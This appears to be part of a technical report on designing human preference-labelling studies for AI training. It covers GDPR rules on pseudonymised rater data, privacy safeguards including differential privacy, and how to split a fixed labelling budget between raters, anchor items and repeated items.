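The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers information about any identified or identifiable person. It uses the term pseudonymisation for measures such as replacing names with codes. Lewis Silkin's *Pseudonymisation the EDPB guidelines and the CJEU Advocate General's opinion* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that nobody should be able to attribute pseudonymised data to a specific person without extra information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A file of comparisons labelled with a rater code such as R-0417 would count as pseudonymised if the team stored the list of names separately and protected it.

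Pseudonymised data can still be personal data. In draft guidelines of January 2025, the EDPB treated it as personal data if someone could attribute it to a person by using additional information, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB was still working on the guidelines in February 2026, after a court ruling had complicated the question.

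The ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. A press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out the main findings:

- Personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them.
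- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people behind the codes.
- The agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them at the time of collection. Deloitte's ability to identify them didn't matter.

The Court was interpreting the rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR. Under that reasoning, coded rater data are personal data for a developer that holds the key, but may not be for an independent university that receives only codes and choices. They are still personal data when a contractor analyses them on the developer's behalf, because the test is then whether the developer can identify people. The developer must also tell raters at the outset if it plans to share their data with outside researchers, so it needs to decide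 on sharing before collecting the first label.

Data protection law may still apply to a developer that leaves raters' names with a data vendor. According to the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A developer that can ask the vendor to invite rater R-0417 back seems to meet that definition, even if it never learns the rater's name.

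Publishing a dataset raises the standard further, because anyone can obtain the file, including the recruitment platform, which knows the raters' names. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. A few raters with rare traits can therefore bring the whole file under the GDPR, unless the team separates their records from the rest. A licence that forbids re-identification may help, but the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

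#### Sensitive traits

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Many of the traits that define known subgroups fall into these categories. To use them, a developer needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a limited set of exceptions, such as explicit consent. A developer that can't process these traits separately from the rest of a dataset has to treat the whole dataset as sensitive, which is a good reason to keep them in a separate file.

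Latent subgroups can also reveal sensitive traits. An analyst who finds an 88% chance that rater R-0417 belongs to the group that prefers religious condolences has inferred something close to a religious belief. A careful developer would protect that label as well as a recorded religion.

#### The Digital Omnibus

The law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. As European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* explains, the amendments would mean that a later recipient's ability to identify someone does not by itself make data personal for the organisation that passes them on. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they argued was inconsistent with the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection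 Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions.)

The Council, which represents the member states, removed the new definition from a draft in February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). It agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal, and describes the article as reflecting the *SRB* ruling. But the campaign group noyb warns that user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

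The Council's position isn't law. In late November 2026, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position. Teams planning data collection now should follow the existing rules.

### What each safeguard does to detection

Some safeguards reduce the risk to raters at almost no cost to analysis, while others remove the information that would reveal a subgroup.

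| Safeguard | Effect on finding latent subgroups | Effect on finding known subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Random code for each project | None within a project | None within a project |
| Separately held key | None | None |
| Coarser traits | None | Blurs small groups |
| Suppressing small cells | None if linked choices remain | Hides small groups |
| Tiered access | None for approved analysts | None for approved analysts |
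| Deletion dates | None until the codes go | None until the traits go |
| Releasing group estimates only | Outsiders can study only what the team chose to release | Outsiders can study only what the team chose to release |

#### Codes and keys

Project-specific codes prevent an analyst from checking whether rater R-0417's preferences among condolence messages lasted from one project to the next, but they don't limit analysis within a single project. A team can also give outside recipients different codes from the ones it uses internally, which ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* recommends to limit the damage from a breach.

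The key links codes to people, so the team needs it to invite raters back or to delete the records of those who withdraw. The vendor or one designated employee can hold the key, and analysts can work with only the codes.

When publishing data, a team could go further and give each rater a separate code for each topic. In the running example, 13 condolence choices under one code are enough to recognise 90% of minority raters. Splitting a typical Community Alignment record of 67 choices into five blocks of about that size would make each published record less distinctive. But outsiders could no longer tell whether the raters who want religious replies also want blunt ones. If the file included free text, they could also use writing style to link a rater's blocks back together.

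#### Coarser traits and small cells

Using three age bands, two religious categories and four regions would reduce the 2,000 combinations to 240. If all combinations were equally common, only about three of the 1,500 raters would have a unique combination, compared with 700 before.

The loss in detectability depends on which groups the team merges. Suppose the 4% group, 20 of 500 raters, corresponds exactly to one recorded religion and chooses the secular reply 60 percentage points less often than everyone else. That gap is about 6.6 times its standard error. If the team merges the group with 80 raters who share the majority's tastes, the gap shrinks to 12 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. An analyst might still notice the gap, but would conclude that all 100 raters were slightly less secular than average.

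Dropping a trait altogether may be cheaper if a pilot shows that it predicts little about raters' choices.

Another common safeguard is to withhold results for any cell with fewer than, say, ten people, but this hides the groups that the team most wants to study. In a representative sample of 300, the 4% group would have about 12 members. If a table split them by gender, the team would normally have to withhold results for at least one gender, and often for both.

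Withholding results for small cells may not protect the raters in them. If a team publishes one total for all 500 raters and another for the 496 in large enough cells, anyone can subtract one from the other to learn how the remaining four answered. The EDPB gives a similar example in which two sets of salary totals reveal one engineer's pay. Recruiting enough raters for each cell to meet the minimum size is a better solution. DIVE averages 21 raters per cell, so most of its cells would meet a minimum of ten.

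#### Access and deletion

Tiered access gives different people different parts of the data. A public file might contain only rater codes and choices on prompts that the team wrote, without traits, dates or free text. Such a file would be enough to find latent subgroups, and it comes closest to the opinion surveys that the EDPB thinks may pass its linkage test. Approved researchers could work with the traits on a secure server, and only the team would hold the key.

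Restricting access reduces both legal and practical risk, because outsiders can't identify anyone from a file they can't open. But the EDPB doesn't consider access controls enough on their own, and expects the organisation to consider what everyone with access could work out. Restricting access also means fewer people can check the team's claims about its raters.

Deletion works best in stages. The team can destroy the key once it has finished inviting people back, then delete the free text and traits. The codes should go last, since deleting them leaves only pooled data. Setting deletion dates makes sense even if the current risk looks small, because identification tends to get easier as techniques improve and outside information accumulates. But a team can't delete copies that other people have downloaded.

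#### Releasing group estimates only

A team can sometimes give analysts most of what they need without sharing individual records. With seven interchangeable anchor items, it could publish just eight numbers: how many raters made no secular choices, how many made one, and so on up to seven. Outsiders could then fit their own models with up to four groups, but they couldn't look for groups that differ on any other subject.

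Group results can also expose individuals. If a team reports that its five Brazilian raters chose the religious reply 100% of the time, it reveals how each of them answered. The EDPB describes a manager who receives only totals from a staff survey but learns from them that everyone on the team gave low scores.

### Differential privacy for whole raters

Most of these safeguards depend on guesses about what outsiders know. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever they know, by limiting how much any one record can affect the published result. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

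$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

At ε = 0, the record has no influence, while at ε = 1 it can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Procedures usually enforce this limit by adding random noise.

How well differential privacy protects a rater depends on whether a record is one comparison or all of that rater's comparisons. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to HH to limit the influence of any single dialogue pair on the trained model, but a rater may contribute many pairs. If each comparison has a guarantee of ε = 1, a rater with 67 comparisons is guaranteed only ε = 67. That rater's data could then change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, which offers no meaningful protection for a preference that shows up across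 all of the rater's choices.

To protect all of a rater's comparisons together efficiently, the procedure must limit their combined influence, which requires rater identifiers that the public HH file lacks. A company that discards identifiers to protect privacy may therefore make it harder to give raters one of the strongest protections available.

#### Prolific raters need more noise

Suppose a team wants to publish how many of HH's 169,352 comparisons favoured the longer response. A standard method adds random noise to the count. The average size of the noise is the most that one comparison or one worker could change the count, depending on which is being protected, divided by the privacy parameter ε. At ε = 1, protecting single comparisons adds noise with an average size of 1. If the most prolific workers made 6,800 comparisons each, protecting whole workers raises that average to 6,800,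 or 4% of all comparisons.

The team could instead use at most 360 comparisons from each worker. If the other 95 workers made about 360 each, the noise would fall to less than 1% of the remaining total, but the team would discard three quarters of its data. Spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over more raters avoids that loss.

The number of results also matters. The table shows the average noise in a group's published rate of secular choices when each rater's overall guarantee is ε = 1 and the group's size is public. The sampling error assumes one answer per member.

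| Members of the group | Standard error from sampling | Average noise, one anchor item | Average noise per item, 13 anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 20 points | useless |
| 20 | 9 points | 5 points | 65 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 1 point | 13 points |

Each rater's answers affect all 13 results, so each result needs 13 times as much noise. Another type of noise grows only with the square root of the number of items, but gives a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. If the team first averages each rater's 13 answers and publishes a single rate for the group, that rate needs only as much noise as one item would. Oversampling the group also helps, because the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of members, while the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

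#### Who adds the noise

In these calculations, raters have to trust the team with their true answers. Alternatively, a rater's device could randomise each answer before sending it. To keep the total ε at 1 for a rater who gives two answers, the device would report the true choice only 62% of the time for each answer and the opposite choice otherwise.

The two-comparison test for persistent disagreement in the running example would then need about 126,000 raters instead of 275. If the team kept the true answers and added noise only when publishing the covariance, the test would need only modestly more than 275 raters.

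A company can't publish each rater's group and still give raters strong privacy protection, however large the sample. At ε = 1, a published result can raise the chance that R-0417 belongs to the 10% minority to at most 23%, and reaching 97% would require an ε of at least about 5.7. The company can still sort raters internally and train a separate model for each group, but if it releases those models, it also needs to limit each rater's influence on them.

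## How should a fixed labelling budget be divided?

Storing a rater identifier creates a privacy risk but uses none of the labelling budget. The other design choices all draw on that budget, so a team that can afford 10,000 comparisons has to hire fewer raters if it wants more comparisons from each, and cover fewer prompts if it sends the same item to many raters.

| Choice | What the team gives up | Example |
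|---|---|---|
| Storing identifiers | No comparisons | All 10,000 remain available |
| More comparisons per rater | Raters | Going from 10 each to 100 each cuts the pool from 1,000 raters to 100 |
| Anchor items | Distinct prompts | Ten anchors judged by 100 raters use 1,000 comparisons on ten prompts |
| Repeat items, which a rater sees a second time | New prompts and new raters | Two repeats from each of 100 raters use 200 comparisons |
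| Oversampling | Recruitment money, and precision for the whole population | Raising a 4% group to 20% of 500 raters leaves the precision of 431 |

Storing identifiers is therefore an easy decision on cost. The rest depend on what the team wants to find.

### Three ways to spend 10,000 comparisons

Suppose every comparison includes the religious contrast from the running example, and the analyst knows there are two groups but not who belongs to each.

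| Design | Expected minority raters | Standard error of minority's share | Shows stable differences? | Estimates both groups? | Assigns raters to groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 raters, 1 comparison each | 1,000 | Can't be estimated | No | No | No |
| 1,000 raters, 10 each | 100 | 1.0 point | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| 100 raters, 100 each | 10 | 3.0 points | Yes | Yes, but from few people | Almost always |

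The first design recruits the most minority raters but can't find them, because nobody answers twice. It's still useful for comparing known subgroups.

In the second design, about 68 of the 100 minority raters pass the 97% mark for confident assignment, and another 20 just miss it. Assigning every rater to their likelier group misplaces about nine of the 1,000. The estimate of the minority's share is almost as precise as it would be with a full membership list. The number of comparisons per rater isn't critical, since 2,000 raters with five each would also give a standard error of about 1.0 point, though 3,333 raters with three each would raise it to 1.8.

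The third design sorts nearly everyone correctly, but its pool of 100 raters might easily contain as few as five minority raters or as many as 16. A group that makes up 1% of the population would be missing from the pool 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A pool of 1,000 would almost certainly include some members of the group.

Ten people may also represent their group poorly, however many answers each one gives. If minority members choose the secular reply 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between members, the standard error of the minority's average would be 3.4 points in this design even with a full membership list, compared with 1.6 points in the second design.

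The second design looks best here only because every comparison is informative. If only one in ten prompts were a condolence, each of the 1,000 raters would give one useful answer, and the latent groups would be as hard to find as in the first design. Each of the 100 raters would still give ten. Anchor items let a team collect several useful answers from each rater without asking for a hundred comparisons.

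### What studies of raters and items found

Most research on this trade-off concerns evaluation. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to allocate a fixed number of human labels when comparing two models. They fitted simulated answers to five sets of real answers, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and two questions about job-related tweets. One simulated model answered exactly as the human population did, while the other's answers came from a distribution mixed with random noise.

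The study tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item, to find when a statistical test could detect the better model. The table shows the smallest tested budget that succeeded and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. The noise made up 30% of the mixture.

| Data | Matching the most common answer | Matching the full spread of answers |
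|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| Offensive text | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Job tweets, other question | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

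Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work in *Building better AI benchmarks* as showing that one to five raters per item is often too few. That's fair for teams that care about the spread of opinion, but one or two raters did best at matching the most common answer on four of the five sets. Even for the spread, confidence intervals were narrowest with ten raters or fewer, so the best number depends partly on which statistic a team reports.

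The simulation also drew every answer to an item independently of the answers to other items. No simulated rater had tastes that carried over from one item to the next, so the results can't show how many comparisons to collect from each person.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) relaxed that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real answers from datasets with rater identifiers, either keeping each rater's answers together or drawing raters afresh for each item. On DICES, with 5,000 labels and the most common answer as the target, keeping answers together raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045, so ignoring who gave each answer had made the evidence look stronger than it was. For one measure of the spread, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

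Giving separate groups of raters separate batches required even more labels. Raters had judged the toxic comments in batches of 20, and when the researchers preserved that structure, the smallest successful budget rose from 500 to 2,500 labels on four of their eight measures. This is another reason to have raters from different teams judge some of the same items when the goal is to find subgroups.

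These budgets are rough guides. The researchers drew samples of up to 50,000 labels by reusing answers from the 123 people in DICES, so the samples can't include opinions that none of the 123 held. They left demographic subgroups to future work.

#### More raters can't replace more items

Psychologists face a similar problem when a sample of people responds to a sample of faces, words or pictures. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, worked out the chance of detecting a real effect in five common designs. When everyone responds to the same items, adding participants raises that chance only up to a limit, which depends on the items and can be low.

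Suppose religious and non-religious raters differ by an average of 10 percentage points over all the condolences a team might write, but the gap varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error of the average gap is 20/√10, or 6.3 points, if the team uses ten anchor items. The team would detect the difference about 35% of the time with ten anchors and about 89% of the time with 40.

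Analysts can easily overlook this limit. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the common practice of averaging each participant's responses over the items and then treating participants as the only source of chance variation. This produces many more false positives than the test should allow. In preference data, an analyst might conclude that religious people want blunter condolences when the apparent difference came from two oddly worded anchors.

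A team could get around the ceiling without asking every rater 40 questions by dividing its raters at random into four blocks, each with ten different anchors, although raters in different blocks would then have no items in common. When it repeats the study, it should write new anchors too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this for psychology, and warns that the new set often needs to be larger.

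### A panel inside an ordinary collection

A reasonable compromise is to spend about a tenth of the budget on measuring disagreement and collect the rest as usual. With 10,000 comparisons, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Hire 400 raters and choose 100 of them at random as a panel.
2. Have each panel member judge the same eight anchor items, then judge two of them again in a later session. This uses 1,000 comparisons.
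3. Spend the other 9,000 on fresh prompts, each judged once, with about 22 for each of the 400 raters.
4. Keep every rater's identifier throughout, including for raters outside the panel.

Zhang and colleagues devoted a similar share of Community Alignment to shared prompts but spread it over thousands of them. The panel uses only eight shared prompts so that the analyst can compare all 100 members directly.

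The table below describes what the panel can show if all eight anchors include the religious contrast. The right-hand column is for the whole design scaled up tenfold.

| What the team wants to learn | 100-person panel | 1,000-person panel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the running example's raters differ stably | Almost certain to detect it | Almost certain to detect it |
| Standard error of the minority's share | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
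| Whether milder groups, at 60% and 40%, differ stably | Detects it about 12% of the time | Detects it about 70% of the time |
| Whether a 1% group exists | No members at all 37% of the time | About ten members |

With the smaller panel, the minority's estimated share would typically be between 3% and 17% of raters. Analysts could assign about half of the minority members to their group with 97% confidence. They could learn little about a second division, such as between raters who prefer blunt advice and those who prefer tactful advice. Using four anchors for each contrast would raise the standard error of the religious minority's share to about 5.8 points. Eight anchors are also too few to establish how the groups differ over condolences in general.

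The panel's ordinary comparisons help show whether the division matters in everyday use. Its ten or so minority members would make about 225 of them. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the analyst could estimate how often the minority prefers, for example, the shorter response with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so only large differences would be detectable. Ordinary prompts would rarely reveal the religious views of raters outside the panel, but the team could use these raters' identifiers to invite them to judge the anchors later.

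#### What the repeats are for

Two repeats per person give the team 200 pairs of answers to identical questions. In the running example, raters change their answer 32% of the time, and the team would be able to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error). The repeats help to separate wavering from lasting disagreement.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should make this kind of check before combining anyone's answers. It recommends repeating items across sessions to find people who answer without holding a real opinion. In its analysis of existing data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but the size of the effect suggests that consistency is worth measuring.

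Two repeats are too few to judge an individual rater, however. A typical rater in the running example would change both answers about 10% of the time, so a team that dismissed everyone who did so would lose about ten typical raters from its panel of 100, probably including one from the minority. The repeats are better used to estimate the panel's average consistency.

### What it costs in pay

Pay rates are hard to compare because papers on annotation often omit them, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues found. The table illustrates total pay at an assumed $12 to $40 an hour, excluding platform fees and staff time. The totals are based on the assumptions that a comparison takes two minutes and that each new rater spends ten paid minutes on consent, instructions and a short survey.

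| Design | Hours spent judging | Hours spent getting started | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 raters, 1 comparison each | 333 | 1,667 | $24,000–$80,000 |
| 1,000 raters, 10 each | 333 | 167 | $6,000–$20,000 |
| 400 raters, including the panel | 333 | 67 | $4,800–$16,000 |
| 100 raters, 100 each | 333 | 17 | $4,200–$14,000 |

All four designs collect the same number of comparisons, but the first costs four times as much as the second because so many more people must be paid to read the instructions. The panel's 1,000 comparisons account for only $400 to $1,333 of the pay.

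A standard formula from survey sampling balances the cost of new raters against the cost of more answers. If starting a new rater costs *c* times as much as one comparison, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the cheapest way to estimate an average is to collect about

$$m = \sqrt{c \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

comparisons from each rater. Here *c* is 5, so a correlation of 0.1 gives about seven. Longer instructions or a harder entrance test would justify more comparisons per person, and so would a need to assign individuals to groups.

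Oversampling a group that has no label can cost more than any of this. Screening 2,000 people with three condolences each would take 200 hours of judging and 333 hours of getting started. At the same rates, that would cost about $6,400 to $21,300, not including the second stage.

Specialist vendors also charge for recruitment, training and management. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, so a tenth of it would be $50,000. A developer may reasonably ask what else that money could buy.

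### Would new prompts be a better buy?

A developer's strongest reason to refuse the panel is that its 1,000 comparisons could have covered 1,000 new prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most relevant evidence in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer one response to another, using either 50,000 prompts with one label each or 5,000 prompts with ten labels each.

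The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better. For the single labels, the researchers tried two ways of scoring the model's predictions during training. For the ten-label data, they trained some models to give only the percentage and others to write out their reasoning first.

| Training data and method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts, first scoring rule | 0.076 | 0.089 |
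| 50,000 prompts, second scoring rule | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 prompts, percentage only | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 5,000 prompts, reasoning first | 0.103 | 0.103 |

Each model did best when trained on more prompts. Li and colleagues credit the variety of prompts, but the models trained on one label per prompt also used reinforcement learning, while the rest learned by imitating worked examples. With the second scoring rule, Qwen did worse on 50,000 prompts than on 5,000, so the method matters too. The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters. On a test set with human labels, the best model trained on one label per prompt agreed with the majority only about one percentage point more often than the best one trained on ten.

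Other studies also favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that evaluations with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently from one study to the next than evaluations with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than adding second labels when the budget is large enough.

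The objection is therefore right for most of a training set, so under the compromise each ordinary prompt goes to one rater. The panel, however, is meant to measure the raters themselves. Like the evaluations in *Forest vs Tree* that targeted the full spread of opinion, it benefits from many raters per item. Better predictions of pooled preferences can't replace the panel, because they don't show whether the same people dissent each time.

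The loss to training is also much smaller than in Li and colleagues' comparison, where the number of prompts differed tenfold between datasets. The panel removes only a tenth of the prompts. If a reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, the panel would raise it by about 5%. The panel's comparisons can still be used for training, although hundreds of answers about eight prompts will add little variety.

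A developer who would ship the same model regardless of the panel's results should spend the money on new prompts instead. But a developer has a reason to pay for the panel if the results might lead them to reweight raters, train separate reward models or offer users a choice. They could run it in the first weekly batch. If it showed little stable disagreement on the contrasts it tested, they could spend more of the later batches on new prompts. If it showed a minority of roughly 10%, they would still have most of the budget left to recruit more of those people and write better anchors.
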